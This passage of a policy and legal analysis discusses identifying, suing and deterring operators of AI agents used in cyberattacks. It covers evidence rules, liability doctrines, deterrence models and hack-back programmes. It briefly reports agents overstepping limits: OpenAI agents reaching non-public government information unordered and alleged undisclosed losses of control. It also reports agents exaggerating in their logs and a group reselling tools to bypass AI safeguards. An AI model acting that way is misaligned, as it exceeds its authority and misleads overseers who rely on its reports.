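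The regulation may also not cover every model provider. It applies to online services that let users communicate with one another, and to services that store or process users' data if storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud host clearly qualifies, and a chatbot that keeps past conversations probably does. A provider that only returns answers to a customer's software could argue that it does not.

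Salgado and colleagues warned in June that many EU member states had not yet passed the laws under which providers name a representative, so a judge may not know where to send an order. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported that significant gaps remained on the day the regulation began to apply.

American providers may face conflicting duties when a foreign government orders them to hand over customers' messages. US law generally forbids communications and storage companies to disclose the content directly to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the US, as Britain's and Australia's do. It is unsettled whether AI providers count as such companies. The EU is still negotiating an agreement. In the meantime, a provider can object to an order that would make it break another country's law, and a court then weighs the two countries'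 interests.

The regulation formally covers a Chinese provider with many European users, but fining a company with no assets in Europe would be difficult. It also applies only to criminal proceedings, so a shop owner suing over a website that someone's AI agent overloaded cannot use it.

### What a log proves in court

The side offering a log as evidence must show that it is authentic. In American federal courts, that takes enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what that side claims. A qualified person at the provider can usually certify in writing that the system produces accurate records, and can include a hash of the file, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

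This certificate covers the record, not the events it describes. If an agent wrote that it had stolen 4,000 passwords, the certificate proves only that the agent wrote this. The claim itself may be false, because agents exaggerate, as the records of BOSSAI and GTG-1002 showed. The American rule against hearsay (second-hand statements) may not exclude the claim, because the rule covers statements by people. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability test for expert witnesses. A model fingerprint result that a prosecutor offered without an expert to defend it would be an obvious target.

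The victim's log is therefore still important. If it and the provider's log match file by file and second by second, the victim and the provider would have had to collude to fake the match.

The closest published criminal cases mostly use people's chatbot conversations as evidence of what someone was thinking. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto* describes a former FBI supervisor who allegedly asked ChatGPT how to leave the country. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reviewing the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General. The BOSSAI case could be a fuller test of agent logs as evidence if it goes to trial.

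### Suing people whose names are unknown

American courts let a claimant sue "John Does" and find out who they are later. Microsoft did this in December 2024, when it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, had collected customers' credentials exposed online, used them to get into AI services, and resold the access along with tools for bypassing safeguards. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

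Filing the suit gave Microsoft powers that a private investigator lacks. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the court allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation, which helped it gather more information. When the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, the operation's members speculated online about who the John Does were. An anonymous poster wrote that one of them, "Fiz", had leaked a real first name on two code-sharing sites, and someone posted a link to a matching LinkedIn profile. Others emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame fellow members. People trying to shift blame are unreliable witnesses, but their tips can show investigators which records to ask for.

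On 27 February 2025 Microsoft asked to amend its complaint to name four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) attributes their identification to "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which a court can make others hand over evidence. Microsoft had also identified someone in Illinois, but dropped the civil claim against that person to avoid interfering with a possible criminal case.

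Seven defendants were still unidentified and listed as Does. Microsoft believed they were customers who had used the resold access, and it knew several of them only by an alias or a country. An investigator of agent attacks would most need to identify the customers, because the reseller's customer is the operator. The named defendants' customer records would help only if those defendants kept any and a court can obtain them.

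Sometimes the defendants are never identified. *Order* (2021), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, gave Microsoft a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants do not respond, and a permanent injunction against "John Does 1-2". The case concerned Thallium, a group Microsoft links to North Korea. Such an injunction helps a victim take control of an attacker's domain names, but the victim cannot collect damages from a John Doe. Few victims could afford to try, and a clinic has no equivalent of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit.

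### Claims against someone who can be found

A victim who cannot find the operator may look for another defendant. Each possible one comes with its own difficulty.

| Defendant | What the victim would argue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | It ignored signs of misuse or released an unsafe model | Showing which provider it was, and that it should answer for someone else's crime |
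| Tool's author | They published software that makes attacks easy | The tool has lawful uses, and the author may have little money |
| Careless operator | They set up or supervised the agent badly | Finding them |
| Hacked intermediary | It left keys or servers unprotected | Courts often find no duty to protect strangers from a third party's crime |

Most lawsuits over these incidents would be negligence claims. According to a California Legislature analysis, a claimant in California has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Many victims of agents will have lost only money, and judges are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses to people who have no contract with the defendant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's highest court refused to compensate local businesses that had lost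 income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

Since 1 January 2026, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which the banned defence had succeeded. As an example of an attempt, it cites Air Canada, which told a tribunal that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline lost and had to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

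TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI's behaviour. The final text largely addresses that concern by expressly allowing evidence on causation and foreseeability. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, could not defend a Californian lawsuit by saying that the agent wrote the blog post by itself, but could argue that nobody would have expected it to. The claimant must still find out whose agent it was before the law can help.

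Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which the attorney general filed on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state argues the company's practices are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large, and wants the court to order changes and take any profits from those practices. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

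In California's case against OpenAI, the operator's identity is not in dispute, but the evidence of what it knew is in its own files. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told it of more than 80 losses of control while publicly reporting 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attorney general also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little beyond public material. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents once each, the total would be $400,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

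### Europe's product rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. The directive calls liability without fault the only adequate way to apportion risk fairly. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a missing security update can count as a defect while the manufacturer still controls the software.

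The directive is unusually helpful to victims of unknown attackers because a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party's act also contributed to the harm. If a hacker's agent gets into a family's home server through a flaw that makes the product defective, the family can claim compensation from the manufacturer for photographs the agent destroyed, even if nobody finds the hacker.

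The directive does not help a company robbed by an agent, because it covers only harm to natural persons: death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used purely for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive exempts free software that its author publishes outside any commercial activity, which would probably protect the author of a free hacking framework, though not a company selling a paid edition. The rules apply only to products put on the market after 9 December, and each country has to pass its own law. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament.

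Another proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over a defendant's fault, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Both powers would have helped a claimant who already suspected a particular system. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

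### One loss and three possible providers

Suppose an agent causes a loss of 1,000,000. The evidence shows that it ran on a hosted model from provider A, B or C, but not which one. The three have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, respectively. Suppose also that all three were careless about misuse, which is a large assumption.

Under the ordinary rule the victim gets nothing, because no provider, not even A at 50 per cent, is more likely than not to be responsible.

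American courts have made two well-known exceptions. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which of them had fired it. California's Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that the pellet was not his, an approach known as alternative liability. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Around 200 companies had made it, and decades later a daughter could rarely show which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each maker had to pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that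 it had not made the pills in question.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative liability | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 in total |
| Market share | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Market share, but C is out of the court's reach | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Market share, if 40 per cent of such attacks use no provider | 300,000 | 180,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 |

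Alternative liability lets the victim collect everything from whichever company can pay, and that company can then try to recover part of it from the others. Market-share liability is fairer over many cases. If the three providers' models caused harm in proportion to their market shares, A, with half the market, would pay half of every loss, and its total bill would be the same as if it had paid in full for only the losses its own models caused.

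The last row drops the assumption that the model was hosted. If operators ran their own open-weight models in 40 per cent of such attacks, there is a 40 per cent chance that none of the three was involved. Charging them the full million would make them pay for attacks they had no part in.

Courts have good reasons to refuse the analogy. Both hunters in *Summers* had fired toward the victim, whereas two of the three providers here would have had no contact with the victim. The makers of DES sold the same drug with the same defect, while models differ in how easily people can misuse them. Market share may also be a poor guide to which provider was involved, because attackers prefer some models to others, as ARTEX's users preferred DeepSeek. A provider with a small share of ordinary business could therefore have a large share of the attacks.

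*Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) is a closer parallel. Relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers, and New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability, partly because guns are not interchangeable and the companies marketed them differently. The court also held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty over how they marketed their guns. A judge could reason similarly about an AI provider when an operator uses its model to commit a crime.

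The best argument for shifting the burden is that providers may be able to show whose service was used. The DES manufacturers could seldom show whose pills a mother had taken, but a provider that still has its logs can search them for the victim's filenames. Requiring it to prove its innocence would give it a reason to search. The same rule would penalise providers that had promised customers not to keep logs, and would lead to more searches of innocent people's prompts.

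### Strict liability, insurance and funds

Some lawyers would make AI developers pay for harm without any proof of carelessness, a rule called strict liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The economist Steven Shavell gave the general reason for strict liability in 1980. Under a negligence rule, a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider whether it is doing too much of the risky activity. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

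Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, took nearly the opposite view in a 2025 proposal to protect developers from lawsuits over their users' misuse if the developers met a private body's safety standards. Ball distrusts courts as a source of technical rules because they act after the harm and case by case. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers he opposes a liability exemption for AI companies, according to ABC News.

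Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked, which is an argument about negligence. The law is generally stricter with people who keep tigers, making them liable for the harm a tiger does even if they locked the cage.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to identify a defendant. It would help most when the victim can name and sue the provider of a hosted model. It might also push malicious operators towards open-weight models, where there is often no company to sue.

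Weil would also make insurance compulsory, so that a developer could not escape a large claim by going bankrupt. Partly because insurers have little loss history to use in pricing such policies, Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort for the largest losses.

Victims can also insure themselves, and an ordinary cyber policy can pay without anyone identifying the attacker. Attribution matters when a policy excludes attacks by certain actors. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, and to agree with customers on how to attribute them. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so weak attribution favours the customer. Merck's insurers tried to rely on a war exclusion in a dispute over the NotPetya malware,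 which the American government had blamed on Russia. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the exclusion's wording did not cover that kind of attack.

For uninsured victims, the nearest model is compensation for hit-and-run accidents. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on motor insurers, pays people injured by untraced drivers. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a similar fund for harm caused by robots. The new product directive allows countries to set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who have nobody to claim from.

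A fund for agent attacks would be harder to run. A levy on insurers reaches nearly every honest motorist because a driver needs a registered car, but people who run their own models would pay nothing into a fund financed by providers. Companies could also blame an agent for an outage they had caused themselves, so the fund would still need to establish at least that an outsider's agent did the damage, though not whose agent it was.

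## Deterrence when the attacker may not be identified

Courts and governments punish attackers partly to discourage other people from attacking. In the simplest account, a threat of punishment works when

probability of punishment × penalty > gain

The probability of punishment depends on whether investigators can identify the operator and whether somebody can then punish them. Suppose an operator expects to gain 100 from an attack and would lose 1,000 if punished. The expected penalty exceeds the gain whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, for example, it is 200. If renting agents and short-lived servers cuts the probability to 5 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 50 and the attack becomes worthwhile. To deter it again, the government would have to raise the penalty above 2,000.

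Governments cannot keep raising penalties to make up for a lower chance of identifying the attacker. If that chance is 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 to outweigh a gain of 100, and courts can only imprison someone for so long. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. The operator's own estimate of the risk also matters more than the true figure, so an arrest deters other operators only if they hear about it.

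*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that with AI, attacks will need less human supervision, more people will be able to carry them out, and the markers that police use to trace them will become harder to read. Less supervision makes an attack cheaper, which raises the attacker's net gain, and markers that are harder to read lower the probability of punishment. The condition describes one attacker at a time, so it does not account for the larger number of attackers.

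### How one attacker gives the others cover

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a clue, which represents everything she knows about the event, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. She gains from retaliating against the right attacker and loses from retaliating against the wrong one, so she retaliates only when she is sure enough who attacked.

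The evidence can mislead a defender in three ways. The defender may miss the attack, as Iran did for more than a year while Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges and its engineers suspected faulty parts. The defender may also see an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russians seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers as a test. Finally, the defender may blame the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

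Misidentification links the attackers to one another. Suppose groups A and B use the same agent framework and their attacks look identical. If A carries out six attacks for every four by B, the defender's suspicion of B after any attack is 40 per cent. If A then triples its attacks to 18, her suspicion of B falls to 18 per cent (4 in 22), although B has changed nothing. She is now less willing to retaliate against B, so B can afford to attack more often. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as much as before. (This is also why the most aggressive groups are the most attractive ones to frame.)

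Baliga and colleagues think governments make a mistake by planning for one adversary at a time, as they usually do. If the United States concentrates on Russia and China, other attackers have less to fear and attack more, which makes Russia and China less suspect. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers took helicopter specifications and the plans of a Mars orbiter. The trail led to Chinese internet addresses, but the United States did not retaliate. China's reputation gave other attackers a reason to work through Chinese computers, so China could plausibly deny responsibility.

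### When better detection makes deterrence worse

Baliga and colleagues show that a defender who detects more attacks does not always deter more of them. In their example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country. Every detected Israeli attack looks Israeli, while half of the detected Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia 50 per cent.

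Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. The table shows how Iran's confidence changes.

| Stage | Looks Israeli: chance that Israel did it | Looks Saudi: chance that Saudi Arabia did it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 76% | 100% |
| Iran detects every Israeli attack | 76% | 38% |
| Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which now always attacks | 62% | 56% |
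| Iran stops punishing Israel too, which now always attacks | 67% | 50% |

In the model, Iran ends up never retaliating, and both countries attack at every opportunity. The damage comes from detecting attacks without being able to tell who carried them out. Honeypots that reveal more agents, but not who runs them, could have a similar effect. That is no reason to stop building them, because a real defender who detects an intruder can also remove it, while a defender in the model can only retaliate.

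A second example shows how new evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea when a suspicious event involves North Korean servers, even though some of these events are false alarms. Analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but that appears in only a quarter of real attacks. When an event involves the servers but not the snippet, a false alarm now seems more likely, and the United States hesitates to retaliate. With the figures that Baliga and colleagues choose, North Korea then uses 33 per cent of its opportunities to attack, up from 25 per cent. Providers' records could have a similar effect. If investigators come to expect a provider account behind every real agent attack, they may take an incident without one less seriously, which would help operators who run their own models.

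Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. They include reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute correctly, as a canary does when it leads to the right account.

### Many cheap and short-lived attackers

The model assumes a fixed list of attackers and a defender who knows roughly how aggressive each one is. These assumptions suit a foreign ministry worried about five states, but they fit poorly when anyone with a downloaded framework can attack. If 1,000 operators are equally likely to be responsible, a defender who wants to be 75 per cent sure which one did it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. A test with a ratio of 19 would raise the probability she assigns to the right operator from 0.1 per cent to less than 2 per cent. A payment record or a seized laptop can supply a ratio of thousands, but matching techniques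 cannot.

Baliga and colleagues also assume that a defender who knows who attacked will want to retaliate. For a small fraud, the investigation and trial may cost far more than the loss. The models of crime waves that they mention for contrast seem closer to the facts here. In these models police time is limited, so each offender is less likely to be punished when there are more offenders. If the police can solve 100 cases a year and there are 500 attacks, each attacker has a 20 per cent chance of punishment. With 2,000 attacks the chance falls to 5 per cent, as in the opening example, even though no one has become harder to trace. Crime in these models can also settle at either a low or a high level, so a temporary surge may lead to a lasting increase.

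In the model by Baliga and colleagues, retaliation immediately follows the attack, but real investigations take months. By then, a short-lived operator has abandoned the server and the account, so blocking either does not hurt them. The people behind an attack cannot disappear as easily, and Taiwanese police found the three suspects in the BOSSAI case at home.

### Whether to accuse anyone

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) observe in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* that victims often stay silent even when they know who attacked. For example, Syria did not accuse Israel of destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. An accusation it could not back up would only have made Syria look weak.

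In their "blame game", an attacker is vulnerable if an accusation would hurt it, and a victim is knowledgeable if it can tell whether that is so. A victim without that knowledge should accuse when

v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here v is the victim's estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, g is what the victim gains by accusing a vulnerable attacker, C is what it loses by accusing an invulnerable one, and n is what it loses by doing nothing. With C at 50, g at 30 and n at 10, the victim should accuse only if v is at least 50 per cent. If public anger raises n to 35, the threshold drops to 19 per cent. Governments under pressure to respond will therefore accuse on weaker evidence, which is worrying when evidence is easy to fake.

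When a victim is not confident enough to accuse, a vulnerable attacker holds back only if the chance that the victim is in fact knowledgeable exceeds the attacker's gain divided by its loss from blame. This is the same as the opening condition, so a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000 again give a threshold of 10 per cent. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's attribution. Edwards and colleagues conclude that improving attribution is rarely worthwhile for a victim, and that the victim does better to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss.

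This conclusion depends on what makes an attacker vulnerable. The game has two players with reputations and a future relationship. A contractor who works for three weeks under a false name does not care about a public accusation and is therefore invulnerable in the game's terms, but would care very much about being arrested. Better attribution can therefore help deter operators who live somewhere with a functioning police force and an extradition treaty, but not those whom no court can reach.

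Edwards and colleagues also consider how an accident or a third party can start a conflict between two governments at peace. Agents make such accidents more likely. OpenAI's agents reached non-public Australian government information without anyone ordering it, and a government that could not trace them might reasonably have suspected a foreign state.

### Large attacks and small ones

The political scientist Jon Lindsay was more optimistic in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), arguing that failures to deter minor attacks reveal little about deterring major ones, because victims of major attacks will pay for a thorough investigation and governments will accept the consequences of punishing someone. Ambitious attacks are also more complicated, which gives the attacker more chances to make mistakes. Edwards and colleagues summarise the practical advice as deterrence for high-value targets and better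 defences for the rest.

The speed of the Binance investigation supports the claim that larger losses lead to more effort to find the attacker. If victims spent 1 per cent of their losses on that search, Binance would have spent $63 million, and a clinic that lost $20,000 would have spent $200.

Agents make it easier to commit a large crime through many small thefts. An operator whose agents take $1,000 from each of 5,000 people makes $5 million, but no victim has lost enough to justify an investigation. Someone would have to notice that the 5,000 cases are connected, which is difficult when thousands of other operators use the same tools. It is less clear that agents protect an ambitious attacker from mistakes. They let one person run an operation that used to require a team, but BOSSAI's operator still left the evidence on an exposed server.

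### Better defences

A defender can also deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed, which analysts call deterrence by denial. This does not require knowing who the operator is. In the opening example, an operator with a 5 per cent chance of punishment expects to lose 50. If better defences make the attack fail more than half the time, the expected gain drops below 50 and the attack is no longer worthwhile, assuming that failed attempts carry the same risk of punishment.

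The low price of trying again undermines deterrence by denial. The hacker whose agents got into about 100 companies in the autumn paid about $50 in tokens for each. If better defences had halved the number of break-ins, each would have cost $100, which would hardly put anyone off. Denial still protects better-defended companies, but agents may move on to the next target.

Experts disagree about how well defences will hold. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported a June 2026 warning from an international alliance of intelligence agencies that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. By September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quoted specialists who thought that familiar security controls could largely manage the threat. These positions are compatible, because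 controls work only in organisations that apply them, and many small organisations do not.

Senators asked the US government's Super Intelligence Task Force for a national defensive effort in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November. They want hospitals, utilities and small businesses, as well as large companies, to have AI tools that find flaws, write and test fixes, and block attacks before they spread. The letter also describes how disruptive and slow repairs can be. After AI uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, governments and companies took sites offline to fix them. Testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months.

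Denial still requires some identification. According to the senators, major banks have found unauthorised agents in customers' accounts and sometimes cannot tell whether a customer sent them. A bank that blocks every unfamiliar agent will lock out some of its own customers' assistants. This is also misidentification, but it harms the innocent party much less than a prosecution or a counterattack would.

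### Pressure on intermediaries

Operators are short-lived, but most of them depend on companies that last longer. Governments can put pressure on those companies without identifying the operator.

| Intermediary | What it could do | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Ban accounts, keep logs, trace agents | Less privacy for everyone, and no effect on self-run models |
| Tool author | Withdraw the tool or add safeguards | Copies survive, and honest testers lose a tool |
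| Hosting company | Check customers, keep records, cut off servers | Higher costs and less anonymity for honest customers |
| Payment service or exchange | Freeze stolen money | Useful only when the attacker moves money through it |

It takes much less to deter an intermediary than an attacker, because an intermediary earns little from any one bad customer. A hosting company that makes 5 from renting a server to an attacker will lose money on average if it faces a 5 per cent chance of a fine of 200. But the company may respond by refusing anyone who looks risky, including dissidents and people without the right documents.

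Pressure on tool authors seems the least promising, since ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it. Pressure on payment services is more promising, because a thief gains nothing from money that cannot be spent. After the Binance theft, American prosecutors won permission to seize or restrain about 19 per cent of the money without arresting anybody, though that would not be enough to deter a thief who keeps the rest.

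Providers could have most influence over careless operators. Someone who runs a price-monitoring agent without a rate limit saves perhaps an hour's work. The canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose work best on operators like this, so even a modest bill for the damage would outweigh that saving.

### Holding states to what leaves their territory

Some policymakers would go further and hold a government responsible for every attack that starts in its territory, whoever carried it out. Edwards and colleagues describe a precedent outside computing. In 2008 Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, and Israel warned that it would hold Hamas, which governed there, accountable for any further attack. They judged in 2017 that Hamas had usually restrained Islamic Jihad since then.

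In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, the modellers accept that harsher retaliation generally deters more attacks, but warn that this is less clear in cyberspace, where a government may well retaliate against the wrong adversary. Islamic Jihad had to be in Gaza to fire from there, whereas an operator can rent a server anywhere. A rule based on where the traffic came from would therefore let attackers choose which government gets punished.

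A rule based on where the operator lives would be fairer, and it would give governments that shelter hackers a reason to stop them. But the victim would have to find out where the operator lives, which is much of the attribution problem. Due diligence is a narrower version of this rule, under which a government would have to act only on operations it knows about.

### Retaliating against the wrong party

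Fast attacks create pressure for fast responses, and some governments have loosened their controls on retaliation. Baliga and colleagues note that American policy lets the head of US Cyber Command make many retaliatory decisions with little consultation. Their model supports committing in advance to retaliate, because an attacker who expects a response is less likely to attack. But it does not support retaliating more after every clue. When attribution is especially ambiguous, the best policy may be to retaliate less than the defender otherwise would.

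Automated retaliation is most dangerous in those cases. If a system strikes whenever it estimates at least a 90 per cent chance that it has identified the attacker, up to one strike in ten will hit somebody innocent, even if its estimates are accurate. An attacker who frames another party makes the estimates inaccurate. In the 1998 case, the United States had sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to come from, before investigators discovered the teenagers. The United States had time to correct the mistake because people were making the decisions.

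In the Hugging Face break-in, the sources that Hugging Face could see belonged to bystanders or to Hugging Face itself, so an automated counterattack against them would have missed OpenAI.

*Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) favours using AI agents to gather information covertly about attackers. It acknowledges that the agents could reach wrong or politically sensitive conclusions, and that their targets might mistake quiet observation for an attack. It recommends fixed rules, human oversight and complete logs.

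On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that directs the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hacking groups, under federal oversight (Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026)). The memorandum is not limited to attacks by AI. Each company must post a $1 million bond, which it can forfeit by breaching its contract, according to SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026). Companies may not carry out operations that kill or seriously injure people, or target groups directly linked to a foreign government.

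Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the programme as a way for businesses to help deter crime (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. Critics have a good case, because the programme excludes government-linked groups, so a company must determine whether a group has government ties, the hardest step in attribution, before it acts. A company that finds an ARTEX server, for example, cannot tell from the tool whether it is allowed to attack. Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, called the memorandum thin on details. The most important detail here is how much evidence a company needs before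 it strikes.

The stakes are higher between states. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that confident attribution will become impossible and that a minor incident could turn into a major war without the usual stages of escalation. The first prediction is too strong, given how quickly investigators traced the Binance money. The second is more convincing, because a government that expects another strike within minutes may not wait for evidence. The paper suggests confidence-building measures and treaties on the military use of AI, which would at least give governments a way to contact each other during an incident.

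### Has punishment changed anyone's behaviour?

Western governments have responded to hacking with sanctions, operations of their own and public attribution for more than a decade. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds it unclear whether these measures have meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. Deterrence has clearly failed with North Korea, whose thefts have grown even though the United States has sanctioned it heavily and blamed it repeatedly.

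China is the usual example of successful deterrence. The United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, and the following year the two presidents agreed that neither country would steal the other's commercial secrets by hacking. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that Chinese intrusions had fallen steeply. But the fall began more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited a reorganisation of China's military. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the fall may show China was vulnerable to blame, but also that the indictments had little effect on the officers or their government.

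The most relevant evidence on deterring attackers who rent agents comes from rented denial-of-service attacks. "Booter" websites overload a target for a few tens of dollars a month. They have many customers, and those customers are hard to identify. Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured five years of these attacks in *Booting the Booters* (2019). Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined several closures with arrests cut them by about a third for at least ten weeks.

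From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters (denial-of-service attacks for hire) that using them was a crime. The agency did not have to identify any customers to do this. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise.
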